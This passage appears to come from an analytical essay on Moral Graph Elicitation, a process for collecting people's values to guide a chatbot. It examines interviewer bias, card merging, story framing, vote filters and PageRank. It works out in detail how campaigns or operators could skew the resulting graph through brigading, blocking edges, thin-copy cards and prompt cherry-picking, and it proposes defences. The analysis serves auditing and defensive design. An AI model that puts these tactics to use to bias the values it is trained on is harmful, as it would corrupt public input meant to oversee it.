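In MGE, the same model interviews everyone, so m equals n. If we treat the model as one interviewer drawn at random from many possible ones, with the same ρ of 0.01, the factor for 500 people is 5.99 and the survey is as precise as one of about 83 people. With a million participants, that figure rises only to about 100, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. Getting past that limit would require more interviewers.

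Worse, the operator would not see the problem in the data. Suppose an ideal interviewer would find that 30% of participants care about the girl's independence, but the model's questions push this to 34%. With 500 participants, the 95% margin of error would be about four points, so the operator would know that the true figure might be 30%. With 50,000 participants, the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, and the operator would be confident of the wrong number. A larger sample averages out random differences in the model's wording between chats, but it doesn't correct for a habit that appears in every chat.

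Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence that models do have such habits. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is the maximum, the replies that different participants got from the same model scored between 0.88 and 0.90, while the participants' own messages scored between 0.49 and 0.56. Some of the similarity between replies is unsurprising, because every conversation about a dilemma began with the same prewritten question, but participants who wrote quite different messages still got much the same replies.

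The three models also shifted people's priorities in nearly the same direction, which was visible only by comparison with the group that didn't talk to a chatbot. An operator who compared only the three models would have found little difference, with ρ in the formula close to zero, and might have concluded that the interviewer hardly mattered. Models from different companies learn from similar text and go through similar training, so they probably share other tendencies.

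### Testing the interviewer

Using several models and prompts is still worthwhile, because it would reveal any habits they do not share. The operator could randomly assign participants to two versions of the interviewer and compare how often a particular attentional policy appears on their cards. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would require about 356 participants per version, all on the same scenario. In total, that is more than the whole 2023 trial could have provided. The drafting step is much easier to test because it needs no new participants. The operator could give the saved transcripts to several models, ask each for a card, and count how often the main lines agree. This would not test the interviewer's choice of questions.

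Synthetic participants are a threat in the vote, but they could help test the interviewer for bias. Auditors could write a detailed life history with a known value and have a language model play that person in a hundred interviews. If the cards kept missing the known value in the same way, the auditors would have found a bias. A model playing a person may be easier to interview than a real one, so accurate cards would be weaker evidence about the interviewer than inaccurate ones.

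Decoy cards would test how much participants' approval of their cards depends on accuracy. After the interview, the operator would give some participants a card with one important line changed, or someone else's card from the same scenario, and ask how well it represents them. If 89% approved their own card and 80% approved a decoy, most of the approval would not depend on accuracy. The operator could also ask how confident people are in each line, since the Argentine participants were less confident in the altered answers they had failed to notice. Decoys involve deception, so the operator would have to explain them afterwards. The operator would also have to remove them before the software merged matching cards. Showing everyone two honest drafts and asking which is better would avoid the deception.

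Comparing the model with human interviewers is the best test for habits that all models share. The operator could assign a hundred participants to trained people who type in the same chat window and follow the same instructions. The debaters studied by Hackenburg and colleagues took about 95 seconds per reply, so six or seven replies would add roughly ten minutes to each interview, and a hundred interviews might take about 40 hours. To keep participants from guessing who was typing, the operator could slow the model down, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. Human interviewers also have biases, and a team of university graduates might share several. But if people and models with different biases still produced similar cards, neither group's habits could explain much of the result.

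### What an audit can catch

The institute says an outside group could guard against manipulation by AI companies by auditing how chats became cards. The published interview shows what such an audit might involve. Auditors would look for the message behind each line on the card, list what the participant said that the model left out, and check whether each objection changed the draft. Two auditors would work separately and compare notes. For "Religious Adherence", they would find one line with no clear source, a concern for others that had disappeared, and two objections that changed nothing. If auditors read 100 randomly chosen interviews and found no unresolved objections, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of all interviews contained one.

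This kind of audit can catch a card that does not match its interview, but not an interview that went in the operator's preferred direction. If the prompt encourages the model to ask about independence, participants will talk about independence and the cards will record this faithfully. In the published interview, auditors could see that the chatbot had stopped asking about the baby, but not what the participant would have said if it had continued. They would need to run other versions of the prompt with new participants and compare the results.

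Auditors who could read the interviewer's prompt would still miss an operator who had tried many versions and kept the most convenient one. Suppose an operator writes 20 reasonable prompts, and the share of cards about independence varies between them with a standard deviation of three points. The prompt with the highest share would be expected to score about 5.6 points above the average. Nothing in it would look suspicious, and every published interview would be genuine. Auditors would need to see every version and its results, but an operator could hide some by testing them privately.

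An operator could reduce this suspicion by publishing the prompts and the exact model version before the first interview. That would rule out changes during the process but not private tests beforehand. The choice of model is also a problem, because in the 2023 trial OpenAI funded the work, made the interviewer and owned the chatbot that the graph would guide. Outside auditors could read GPT-4's messages but not inspect how its training had shaped them, and they could repeat the interviews only while the company kept that version available.

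On a subject as contested as abortion, it might be better if the operator didn't choose the prompt. Groups on each side could write their own instructions for the interviewer, and each participant would get one version at random. If the resulting cards were similar, neither side could easily blame the prompt. If they differed, the operator would learn how much of the graph depended on who wrote the instructions, and could tell the public before anyone trained a model on it.

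## How pairs of values are chosen, voted on and turned into edges

After the interview, software determines whether the participant's card is kept as a separate value, which stories the participant reads and whether the votes produce an edge. Each step depends on a prompt or a threshold, so someone who knows how these work can use a few interviews to gain disproportionate influence over the graph.

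### Merging cards

Before showing the participant a card the model has drafted, the software converts the card's attentional policies into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and uses it to find the nearest canonical cards for the model to check. Klingefjord and colleagues count two cards as a match only if their attentional policies match strictly, they are about equally detailed, and the cards' authors would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. If there is a match, the participant sees the canonical card instead of the draft.

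Roughly 485 participants got as far as a card. If each contributed one, about 400 of them ended up with a card drafted from someone else's interview. The researchers asked participants afterwards, and 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. The researchers believed they could raise this figure to 99%.

This is a good result, but participants had no way to compare the merged card with the draft it replaced. Someone might think the merged card fits well even though it omits a concern from their draft. The operator could show people both cards without labels and ask which is closer to what they meant. If most had no preference, the merging would be doing little harm.

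Merging stops a group from gaining weight by submitting the same value many times, but it also gives early participants more influence than late ones, because the first card to express a value becomes the canonical card and its wording is used for later people who express the same value. Among the women who had faced a decision about abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came from 22% of their 60 conversations, or about 13 people. Klingefjord and colleagues present its rise in the ranking as evidence that the process surfaces expertise, but whoever described the value first supplied its wording, and that person may not have been one of those women.

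A coordinated group can exploit this rule. Suppose fifty members of a campaign and ten other people hold the same value and take part in random order. Their numbers give the campaign no extra weight, but there is an 83% chance that one of its members comes first and sets the wording for all sixty. In an open process, they could make this more likely by signing up on the first day.

The title is the easiest part of a card to exploit. The software compares only attentional policies, but voters also see the title and summary. An early participant could ask for a title that sounds like a slogan, and later participants with the same policies would get that title too.

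An attacker could also try to keep cards from being merged. The matching criterion is strict, so a card that differs from an existing one in a single attentional policy should stay separate. To weaken "Informed Autonomy", an attacker could submit several near-copies of it. If sixty people would have voted on moves to the original card, and the software instead split them evenly between the original and three copies, each pair would get only fifteen votes. Loosening the criterion in the prompt would prevent this but would also merge values that people consider different.

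A better solution would be to collect all the cards first, group them, and have the model write each canonical card from every draft in its group. No single participant would then control the wording, although a large campaign could still influence it. Participants would have to come back on another day to vote, and some would not.

### Who judges which story

The model chooses which pairs of values get a story, and participants judge only those pairs. Each of the three scenarios had about 28 cards, which makes about 1,100 possible pairs within scenarios, and the graph has 100 edges. Even if people judged several hundred pairs, most of the possible pairs were never put to a vote. Two cards may therefore lack an edge because people disagreed about the pair, because too few people judged it, or because the model never paired them.

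Showing people the three stories closest to their own card has an advantage, because someone who has just spent ten minutes talking about faith is better prepared to judge a story about faith than one about academic curiosity. In its August post, the Meaning Alignment Institute had planned to ask participants directly whether another value was more comprehensive than their own.

But a group can exploit the selection of stories by closeness much more effectively than a single strategic voter can. If fifty recruits all described "Religious Adherence", the software would probably show most of them the same few stories. They would cast 150 votes, up to fifty on each of three pairs, while the average edge had no more than fifteen votes from all participants. If the software instead assigned stories at random from 100 pairs, the recruits would add an average of only 1.5 votes to each pair.

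Merging makes this easier. If the software measures closeness from the canonical card, recruits' drafts can differ as long as the model merges them into the same card.

When someone takes part also matters. The software writes stories continuously in the background, so the first participants can judge only moves between the few cards that exist by then. A card that first appears in the 450th interview has at most fifty participants left to vote on it, and most of them will have described something else. The method aims to find people with rare experience, but an unusual value from such a person is as likely to arrive late as early, and a late one may get too few votes for an edge.

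Assigning one of each participant's three stories at random would help. A 500-person trial would then produce 500 votes that no participant could have aimed at a particular pair, and the operator could compare them with the other 1,000. With 100 pairs, each would get only about five random votes, too few to decide an edge. But if people whose cards were close to a story voted very differently from everyone else across the whole graph, the operator would know that closeness was affecting the result.

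### How the model writes a story

Klingefjord and colleagues print one story with all its intermediate steps. In the parenting scenario, it moves from the card "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "when motivation is an issue". The model first generates a description of what both values were really about, which is achievement and personal growth. It then generates the claim that curiosity can be a more powerful source of these than discipline alone. Finally, it reinterprets the old card's attentional policies one by one, so that strategies for instilling discipline, for instance, become ways of guiding someone towards their passions.

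The participant sees only the finished story and the two cards. The story's narrator used to follow routines and role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. In a casual conversation with a friend, the narrator discovered a shared interest in astronomy and then spent hours reading about it without needing discipline.

Most readers would probably agree that this person became wiser, but the model wrote the story in a way that makes it hard to disagree. It added the happy ending and the exhaustion, which is not on the "Inspiring Discipline" card. The card does list a sense of achievement among the things to attend to. The story is also about an adult with a new hobby, while the scenario is about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. Someone could think that the narrator became wiser and still doubt that a parent should rely on curiosity to get a child to do fractions. The vote still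 helps decide how a chatbot advises that parent.

The bias is partly deliberate. The researchers wrote the prompts to make each move seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, because they wanted people to consider whether the new value clarified the old one, not which they liked. They found that participants could make this judgement when they read about the move as a story. The story also gives people a reason to change their minds, much as other members do in a citizens' assembly. Afterwards, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants.

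Klingefjord and colleagues had not measured how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope eventually to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' chats. The published interview contains one such story, in which the "Religious Adherence" participant told the chatbot that she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. Her story is about moving towards religious guidance, and a participant who had left a strict church could probably tell an equally sincere one about moving away from it. With real stories, the model would no longer invent them, but the operator would still have to choose which ones to show.

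### Reversing the story

The simplest way to measure the stories' influence is to write one for each direction of a pair. Half the participants judging the pair would read about someone who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half about someone who moves from curiosity to discipline, perhaps a person who kept abandoning hobbies until a strict teacher showed them how satisfying it is to finish something.

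Let f be the share of readers who say that the person in the original story became wiser, and r the share who say the same about the reversed story. Because the operator assigns the stories at random, the two groups should hold much the same views. At least this share of people would then approve of the move in whichever direction they read it:

f + r − 1

If 80% approve of the original story and 55% approve of the reversed one, at least 35% would have approved of both. Two different values can't each be wiser than the other in the same context, because a wiser value is supposed to remove the need for the other. Those people must therefore have been responding at least partly to the story.

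If people are judging the values, r should be low wherever f is high. For two unrelated values, both shares should be low, because neither move is a gain in wisdom. The formula gives only a minimum for the stories' influence, so a negative result would not prove that they had none, but a clearly positive result would be hard to explain without it.

This test would be inexpensive. With 500 participants and three stories each, the operator would get 750 votes in each direction, enough to estimate the average of f + r to within about five percentage points, or a little more because each person votes three times. Estimates for individual edges would be imprecise, since each edge would get only seven or eight votes in each direction. A third group could see the two cards without a story, to test whether the original story raises approval above what the cards get on their own.

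Klingefjord and colleagues do not report a test like this. The nearest result is the Swedish experiment in which many people accepted and defended the opposite of their own moral opinions. But those participants believed the altered answers were theirs, whereas a reader of a transition story knows it is about someone else and may find it easier to disagree.

The trial provides some evidence that people could resist the stories. Participants agreed that "Igniting Curiosity" was wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" when motivation is an issue, but they did not agree on which was wiser between "Igniting Curiosity" and a card about a healthy family environment. If a good story could persuade people to accept any move from one value to another, they should have accepted one there too. But the researchers chose this single example to illustrate the method, and they do not say how many people judged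 that pair.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's October report comes close to proposing this test. It considers whether a superintelligent AI could extend the moral graph and have people check the new edges. One condition is that the AI must not be able to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. A reversed story tests whether a model can do this, which matters as much for GPT-4 and an edge about homework as for a superintelligence.

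### From votes to edges

The two accounts of the trial describe different ballots. According to the October report, participants could say that a move from one value to another was an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a shift to an unrelated or parallel concern, or that they were unsure. Klingefjord and colleagues mention only yes, no and not sure. On the three-option ballot, a "no" could mean that the person became less wise or that they started to care about something else.

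The rules for creating an edge also differ, since only the October report has the filters against opposition and scattered answers. A footnote in that report mentions three checks but lists only these two. The report doesn't give thresholds for a "substantial minority" or for scattered answers, and refers readers to the project's code for details.

The numbers of edges do not match either. The October report had 71 candidate edges, and the team dropped two, leaving at most 69. The later account gives 100 edges and says that the researchers left out about 4% of cases because of unresolved conflict. The team may have lowered the minimum number of votes, or counted a pair twice when it appeared in two contexts, but neither document explains the change. If the team did lower the minimum, about 31 of the 100 edges have fewer votes than it previously required.

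The average edge has only about fifteen votes, so chance has a large effect on the result. If exactly half the population would say yes to a move, fifteen randomly chosen voters would produce a yes majority half the time, so a bare majority rule would create many edges by chance. A rule requiring at least eleven yes votes out of fifteen would pass such a move only about 6% of the time, but would still pass a move that 80% of the population supports about 84% of the time. The two filters in the October report therefore make sense for a small trial.

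### A minority veto

The filter for scattered answers uses entropy, a measure of how evenly votes are spread over the options. If pᵢ is the share of voters who choose option i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the votes is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest, at two bits, when the four answers are equally common. If 16 people say "wiser", one says "less wise" and three are unsure, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If six more people then say "less wise", the entropy rises to 1.30 bits, although 62% still say "wiser".

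Whether those six people would block the edge depends on the limits in the code. The table shows how many "less wise" votes, added to the same 20 votes, would be needed to block it under several possible rules.

| Rule that removes the edge | Extra "less wise" votes needed | Share still saying "wiser" |
|---|---|---|
| Half or fewer say "wiser" | 12 | 50% |
| At least a third say "less wise" | 9 | 55% |
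| At least a quarter say "less wise" | 6 | 62% |
| At least a fifth say "less wise" | 4 | 67% |
| Entropy above 1.2 bits | 4 | 67% |

Another weakness of the entropy filter is that it measures only how much people's answers differ, not whether they oppose the edge. If the six newcomers had called the two values unrelated, an answer nobody else had chosen, the entropy would have risen to 1.46 bits instead of 1.30. An attacker therefore does best to pick an unpopular answer, and "unrelated" also looks much less hostile than "less wise". The filter for opposition would not count these votes as opposition.

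An average edge in the trial is even easier to block. Suppose twelve people say "wiser", one says "less wise" and two are unsure. With a limit of 1.2 bits, three more "less wise" votes or two "unrelated" votes would remove the edge. Two attackers voting "unrelated" would need about half an hour in total, and because each votes on three stories, they might remove three edges.

Creating an edge against people's honest judgement is much harder than blocking one. If fifteen sincere voters split evenly between "wiser", "less wise" and "unsure", an attacker would need 18 extra "wiser" votes to bring the entropy below 1.2 bits. The rule therefore protects the graph well against attempts to add edges but poorly against attempts to block them. Blocking a single edge can be enough to keep someone's favourite card in first place, because a card can lose its place when an edge leads from it to another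 card.

The treatment of loops creates another kind of veto. Suppose people have agreed that card B is wiser than A and that C is wiser than B. If people then vote that A is wiser than C, the three edges form a loop. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored every edge of the trial's one loop. Under that policy, one false edge from C to A also removes two edges based on honest votes. The false edge would still have to pass the filters, but fifteen recruits who all voted the same way would produce an entropy close to zero if the model had written a story for that pair and few other people had judged it.

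The October report can also be read as describing a milder policy, in which the team does not add an edge that would complete a loop. Honest edges would then survive if the team considered them first, but neither account gives the order in which it considered edges.

### The case for caution

The best reasons for the strict rule concern minorities. If a bare majority could create an edge, 55% of participants could declare the faith of the other 45% less wise than their own outlook, and a developer might train a chatbot accordingly. The Meaning Alignment Institute designed the process for questions with an answer that most people on each side can accept, and wanted it to resist misuse by majorities against minorities. Blocking an edge when many people object fits that aim. It also limits brigades, which cannot push through an edge that a quarter of voters reject.

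A false edge is also a more serious mistake than a missing one, because a developer would wrongly conclude that the public considers one value wiser than another. A missing edge only leaves a gap, and where people disagree, Klingefjord and colleagues accept leaving the chatbot some discretion. In the trial, the rule left out few edges, which suggests that honest participants seldom trigger it.

However, that low figure comes from a trial in which nobody had a reason to block anything, and a gap in the graph can favor one side. The chatbot will still answer the girl who asks about an abortion. If the graph gives no order between two values, the model's earlier training, and therefore its developer, determines which one it follows. Or the ranking may put the protected card first because no edge leads away from it. A group that expects to benefit from either outcome can block the edge with a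 handful of votes, without persuading anyone.

The operator could make the veto harder to abuse while keeping most of the protection for minorities. One option is to count only the "wiser" and "less wise" votes and require two-thirds of them to agree, with a minimum number of such votes. In the example with 16 "wiser" votes and one "less wise", blocking the edge would take eight more "less wise" votes, and "unrelated" votes would have no effect. The minimum has to be high enough that a few voters can't create an edge between values that most people consider unrelated. The operator could also publish every blocked edge with its votes, so auditors could see whether the objections came mainly from people with the same card.

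### What the 89% agreed to

The trial's best-known evidence that participants accepted the edges is a figure of 89%, which Klingefjord and colleagues describe in two different ways. In their main results, it is the share of participants who thought their own card had ended up in a fair position between its two neighbours. In an appendix, they report asking people whose value others had judged less wise whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and 89% did. The appendix refers back to the main results for this figure, so both descriptions seem to refer to the same question.

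A participant might think that her card was considered fairly and ranked reasonably, but still want ChatGPT to follow it. People often say something similar after losing an election. She had also just seen that her card ranked above another one, which may have made its position easier to accept.

The two descriptions also concern different cards. The one in the main results is only about the neighbouring card, one step up, while the one in the appendix is about the winning card in that part of the graph, which may be several steps away. Klingefjord and colleagues say elsewhere that participants' judgements seemed to carry over for at least one step and that longer chains need more research.

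The difference affects the argument about manipulation because the appendix presents the 89% as an additional buffer against ideology. On that account, people who arrived with slogans accepted a less ideological card and then preferred an even less ideological winner. If participants said only that their card's position was fair, the trial shows that they tolerated the result. That is useful for legitimacy but gives little evidence about whether they had moved away from the slogan. A future trial could ask separately whether participants think their card's position is fair and whether they prefer the card that actually won.

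## How PageRank ranks the values and how fake support can move it

Once votes have produced the edges, the operator still has to decide which card comes first in each context. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank for this. It needs no further input from participants, but two or three edges between obscure cards can change the winner, and an attacker who knows the formula can work out which edges are easiest to fake.

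### The formula

PageRank follows an imaginary walker around the graph. At each step, the walker has a probability d of following one of the edges that lead out of the current card, chosen at random. Otherwise the walker jumps to a random card. A card's PageRank is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run. In a graph with N cards, it satisfies

PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

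The sum covers every card u with an edge to v, and L(u) is the number of edges leading out of u. The probability d is the damping factor. *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail, 2018) gives its typical range as 0.85 to 0.95. Klingefjord and colleagues do not specify the value they used, so the calculations here use 0.85, the most common choice.

A card with no incoming edges scores (1 − d)/N. If we call this amount b and measure every score in units of it, the formula becomes

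S(v) = 1 + 0.85 × Σ S(u)/L(u)

The walker would get stuck at a card with no outgoing edges, and the wisest cards usually have none. The common solution is to send the walker from such a card to a random one. This raises b equally for all cards and leaves their order unchanged.

### Why votes build on one another

Klingefjord and colleagues chose PageRank because it combines votes from people who judged different pairs. Suppose some participants agree that card A is wiser than card B, and others agree that card D is wiser than card A. Nobody has compared D with B, but the first group's votes still help D, because B passes part of its score to A, and A passes part of its score to D. A simple count of votes for each card would lose this information.

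The rise of "Informed Autonomy" in the trial is one piece of evidence that PageRank helps, because the card ranked slightly lower when the researchers used direct votes instead. The researchers hoped for this result, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

Suppose participants judged card B wiser than card A, and card C wiser than B. A scores b, B scores 1.85b, and C scores (1 + 0.85 + 0.7225)b = 2.57b. Suppose participants also judged another card, D, wiser than each of two cards that have no support of their own. D scores (1 + 0.85 + 0.85)b = 2.70b, which is more than C.

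If gains in wisdom add up, C and D are each wiser than two other values, so there is no obvious reason to prefer D. D ranks higher only because A's support loses another 15% passing through B. Defenders can reply that indirect support should count for less, since the researchers have evidence that judgements carry over for only one step. But the discount also limits the score a chain can produce. The card at the top of a single chain always scores below b/(1 − 0.85) = 6.67b, however long the chain is, while a card with seven unsupported cards pointing to it scores 6.95b.

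| Steps in the chain | Score of the top card | Unsupported cards that another value needs to overtake it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.57b | 2 |
| 3 | 3.19b | 3 |
| 5 | 4.15b | 4 |
| 10 | 5.55b | 6 |
| Any number | Below 6.67b | 7 |

Few cards in the 2023 graph can have had much support, because it had only 100 edges for 85 cards, and those edges were split among several contexts, each with its own ranking. Four extra edges in one context would probably have put almost any card near the top of that context's ranking.

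The choice of d also matters for manipulation because it can decide the winner. At 0.85, a card with four unsupported cards pointing to it beats the top of a five-step chain by 4.40b to 4.15b. At 0.95, which is still in the typical range, the chain wins by 5.30b to 4.80b. An operator could try both settings privately and publish the more convenient result.

The standard formula also gives every edge the same weight. An edge that 8 of 15 voters supported passes on as much score as one that all 15 supported, so an attacker gains nothing from a large majority and can spread voters over more pairs.

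Finally, a card divides the score it passes on among its outgoing edges. Suppose participants also judge an unrelated card, Z, wiser than one of D's two supporters. That supporter now gives D only half as much, so D's score falls from 2.70b to 2.28b and C takes the lead, although nobody has changed their mind about C or D. This division makes some sense on the web, where a link from a page with many links is a weaker recommendation. It makes less sense for values, since learning that Z is also wiser than D's supporter is no reason to think less of D. An attacker could use this to lower a leading card's score without voting against it.

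### Link bombs and link farms

The original PageRank paper claimed that the method was "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests", a claim that Gayo-Avello (2010) quotes and disputes in *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms*. People soon learned to manipulate Google's results by adding links. In one prank, they made the US president's biography the top result for "miserable failure". Adalı and colleagues note that some of these "Google bombs" needed as few as 25 links, although PageRank was only one of several factors in Google's results.

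Adalı and colleagues studied how a group of pages can best promote a target page when they can change their own links but not the target's. They proved that each page in the group should link only to the target, which gives it the highest possible score and position. Linking to one another first, to become more important before supporting the target, is less effective.

In their formulas for a graph that contains only the attackers and the target, links among the attackers weaken the attack. With ten attackers and d = 0.85, the target's score rises to 9.5 times its original value if the attackers link only to the target, 8.4 times if they also form a ring, and 4.6 times if they also all link to one another. The best attack, linking only to the target, is also difficult to prove, because the attackers look like unrelated people who happen to agree.

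In a link farm, the attacker also controls the target page and can link from it back to the boosters. A walker who leaves the target for a booster then returns two steps later with probability d². If K boosters link only to the target and the target links only to them, its score in units of b satisfies

S = 1 + dK + d²S, so S = (1 + dK)/(1 − d²)

Linking the target back to its boosters multiplies its score by 1/(1 − d²), or about 3.6 when d is 0.85. With two boosters, the score rises from 2.70b to 9.73b, well above what any single chain can reach.

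This trick should not work in a moral graph. A link back would create a loop, because participants would have judged each of the two values wiser than the other. If an operator ignores the edges of every loop, as the researchers did with the only one in the trial, the attacker gains nothing from a link back and the target loses that booster's support. Without loops, each unsupported booster adds at most 0.85b, and an attacker has to add boosters one by one.

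### Nobody owns a card's edges

MGE also differs from the web in a way that makes it harder to manipulate. The owner of a web page decides where it links, so a spammer with a thousand pages can link them all to one target. The participant who first described "Religious Adherence" doesn't control the edges from that card. An edge runs from it to another card only if most of the people who judged that move thought it a gain in wisdom. A campaign could fill the graph with fake cards, but without voters they would stay at b and pass no score to other cards.

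An attacker therefore needs to find the pairs of cards where a few voters can change the ranking most. One option is to add an edge from the leading card to the attacker's own. If the leader scores W and has no other outgoing edge, the attacker's card rises to at least b + 0.85W, which exceeds W if W is below 6.67b. With a leader at 2.70b, a single false edge would lift an otherwise unsupported card to 3.30b and into first place.

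But in that vote people judge directly whether the attacker's value is wiser than the best one in the graph, and honest participants may well say no. Suppose 30% of them would say yes and a bare majority creates the edge. If ten honest people judge the pair, five attackers are enough, because eight of the fifteen votes are in favour. If a hundred honest people judge it, the attackers need 41. An operator could make this attack much harder by collecting extra votes on moves away from the leading cards, where a mistake does the most damage.

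The attacker's other option is to build support from below with cards that nobody else cares about, and MGE's method of choosing stories could help with this.

### A group that judges its own cards

Nobody has documented the following attack, and it may not work. It is an analysis of what the published procedure would allow.

Suppose a campaign wants ChatGPT to send the girl in the abortion scenario to the elders of her community. Five recruits take part first. One gives a thoughtful interview about finding an older person who knows the girl, listens without judging and has faced hard decisions herself. The other four describe narrower versions of this value, such as attending only to whether an elder approves or only to which relative is the oldest. The policies differ, so the strict matching criterion should keep the five cards separate.

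These five values are obvious candidates for transition stories, which would naturally lead from each thin card to the thoughtful one. Twenty more recruits then each describe one of the five values. The software shows each recruit the three stories closest to their card, which are likely to be the campaign's own. The recruits cast 60 votes on four pairs, or 15 per pair, which is enough by the trial's standards.

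If all four edges form, the thoughtful card scores 4.40b, which is higher than the card at the top of an honest five-step chain. The campaign would take 25 people a little over six hours of combined time.

Unlike the strategic voters in earlier examples, the recruits don't have to misjudge any story. The thoughtful card really is wiser than its thin copies, and an outsider who saw the stories would probably agree. Filters against opposition or scattered answers would remove nothing. Assigning some stories at random protects an edge against false votes, but here it would help only by spreading the recruits' votes too thinly to create edges. The dishonesty is in the interviews, where people describe poor versions of a value so that the good version can be judged wiser.

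The campaign could go wrong if the model merged the thin cards, wrote different stories or extracted a context in which the leading cards don't compete. The recruits could not see any of this while taking part, but they could practise beforehand because the institute published its prompts.

The same thing can happen without a campaign. Suppose religious participants describe four simple forms of relying on one's faith and one mature form, while people who value independence all describe it in much the same words. The mature religious card could get four incoming edges and the card about independence perhaps one. PageRank would then rank the religious card first, with a score of 4.40b against 1.85b, although nobody had compared the two. When no path connects two branches of the graph, their scores reflect how many lesser cards lie below each, which depends partly on how finely the software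 separates similar values. An operator could raise one branch by instructing the model to merge fewer cards in that part of the graph.

Gayo-Avello describes a related problem on the web, where software generated many of the links that rankings counted as if people had written them. "Powered by WordPress" notices, for example, gave one company's site a great deal of support. In MGE, people vote on each edge, but a model selects which edges they can vote on. A card that the model offers as the wiser value in five stories can gain five edges, while a card it offers in one can gain only one.

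An operator could reduce this problem by using PageRank only within connected parts of the graph and then asking participants to compare the winners directly. Five separate branches would give ten pairs of winners, and collecting 100 votes on each pair would take 1,000 votes, two-thirds of what the 2023 trial could have collected. Participants might often answer that neither winner is wiser. The operator would then know that the votes do not support any order between the branches, and could not have seen this from the PageRank scores.

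### What a ranking cannot detect

Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) proved in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* that no formula using only the graph can prevent this kind of attack.

In their model, a spammer can create any number of new nodes for free and choose where these nodes link. The spammer can also take over existing nodes at a price, except for a trusted set of nodes that are out of reach. The prices of all the nodes that can be bought add up to 1, and so do the scores of all the nodes in the graph. A ranking is σ-spam resistant if there is some way of setting the prices so that the spammer always pays at least σ for each unit of score:

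price of the nodes taken over ÷ total score of the spammer's nodes ≥ σ

Any ranking that ignores which nodes are trusted, including ordinary PageRank, has zero spam resistance. Suppose an identical copy of a graph is placed beside it, with no links between the two. The scores add up to 1, so at least one copy gets half or more of the total. If a spammer created that copy and the other is genuine, the spammer has gained at least half of the total score without buying a single node. The ranking cannot prevent this, because the combined graph looks the same whichever copy is genuine.

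MGE does not fit this model exactly. The software would merge an exact copy of a card with the original, so an attacker would have to write cards that differ just enough to stay separate. More importantly, an attacker cannot add edges at will, because each one needs voters. The proof therefore shows that PageRank itself adds no protection, so all of it must come from controls on who takes part and from how the software distributes their votes.

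The same argument applies to participants. Suppose 500 fake participants copied the interviews and votes of 500 real ones in a different part of the graph, using slightly different cards. A process that treated all 1,000 alike could not distinguish the real half from the fake half. The two leading cards would tie, and one more edge would decide which ranked first.

A ranking can still make small attacks less effective. *Leaders in Social Networks, the Delicious Case* (Lü, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) proposed LeaderRank, a variant of PageRank, for users of Delicious, a bookmarking site where people could follow one another. LeaderRank replaces the walker's random jumps with an extra node linked to and from every user. A user who follows only one person therefore sends half of their score to that person and half to the extra node, whereas PageRank would pass on 85% to that person. In simulations,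 users who gave themselves 10, 50 or 100 fake fans climbed much less under LeaderRank than under PageRank.

In the moral graph, each thin copy would add 0.5 units under LeaderRank instead of 0.85. The campaign's card would still beat the top card of an honest two-step chain, 4.00 to 2.75 in equivalent units. LeaderRank also doesn't use trusted nodes, so the proof by Farach-Colton and colleagues applies to it. An attacker would need more fake support than under PageRank, but could always succeed by adding enough.

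### Starting the walk from trusted cards

The best-known fix is personalised PageRank, in which the walker's jumps always return to one trusted card instead of landing on a random one. A card that the walker cannot reach from the trusted card scores zero, however many other cards point to it. The campaign's five cards would therefore score zero unless participants created an edge to one of them from a card the walker already visits.

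Farach-Colton and colleagues proved that this version is (1 − d)-spam resistant on any graph. A spammer who takes over a node can at worst keep the walker among the spam nodes until the next jump, which comes after 1/(1 − d) steps on average. At d = 0.85 that is 6.67 steps, so the spammer's total score is at most about 6.67 times the score the taken-over nodes already had. To hold 10% of the total score, the spammer would have to take over nodes that already had at least 1.5%.

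The guarantee shows that prices exist at which the spammer has to pay for rank, but not that anyone actually charges them. Farach-Colton and colleagues give the example of a search engine that assigns someone to watch a valuable site, which makes the site more expensive to take over. In MGE, the equivalent would be extra votes on moves away from the cards that the walker visits most.

Personalised PageRank also has a serious side effect, which Farach-Colton and colleagues call distortion. Because the walker keeps returning to the trusted node, that node and its neighbours score too highly. If a moral graph has no loops and the walker goes back to the trusted card after reaching the end of a path, then on each trip it visits the trusted card once and reaches any other card with a probability of at most 0.85. The trusted card therefore always ranks first, even when every participant has judged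 other cards wiser.

Farach-Colton and colleagues instead let the walker stay at a dead end until the next jump. If a trusted card sits at the bottom of a two-step chain, it then gets 15% of the walker's time, the middle card gets about 13% and the top card gets 72%. The ranking now favours the cards where moral learning from the trusted card ends, which is much closer to MGE's aim. An operator who adopted personalised PageRank without changing how it handles dead ends would get nearly the opposite result.

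To reduce distortion, Farach-Colton and colleagues suggest calculating scores separately from several trusted nodes, taking each node's lowest score and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Being close to one trusted node then helps a node only if the others also lead to it. The researchers proved that the result is a form of PageRank. With k trusted nodes, its spam resistance is (1 − d)/3k, or 0.01 for five nodes at d = 0.85, compared with 0.15 for one. On suitable graphs, a modest number of randomly chosen trusted nodes makes the distortion very small.

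The published proofs for the minimum do not cover moral graphs. They assume that the walker can get from any node to any other by following edges, which is impossible in a graph without loops. They also require the walker to forget its starting point quickly, which for a graph of 85 cards and d = 0.85 means in less than a quarter of a step. The idea might still work well in MGE, but someone would have to test it.

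The idea is attractive for contested questions. Suppose one trusted card concerns faith and another concerns independence. A card would score above zero only if participants could reach it from both, by moves they judged wiser. A card one step from the first and two steps from the second has scores of 0.85 and 0.72 before rescaling, and it keeps the lower one. A card that only religious participants would move to gets zero.

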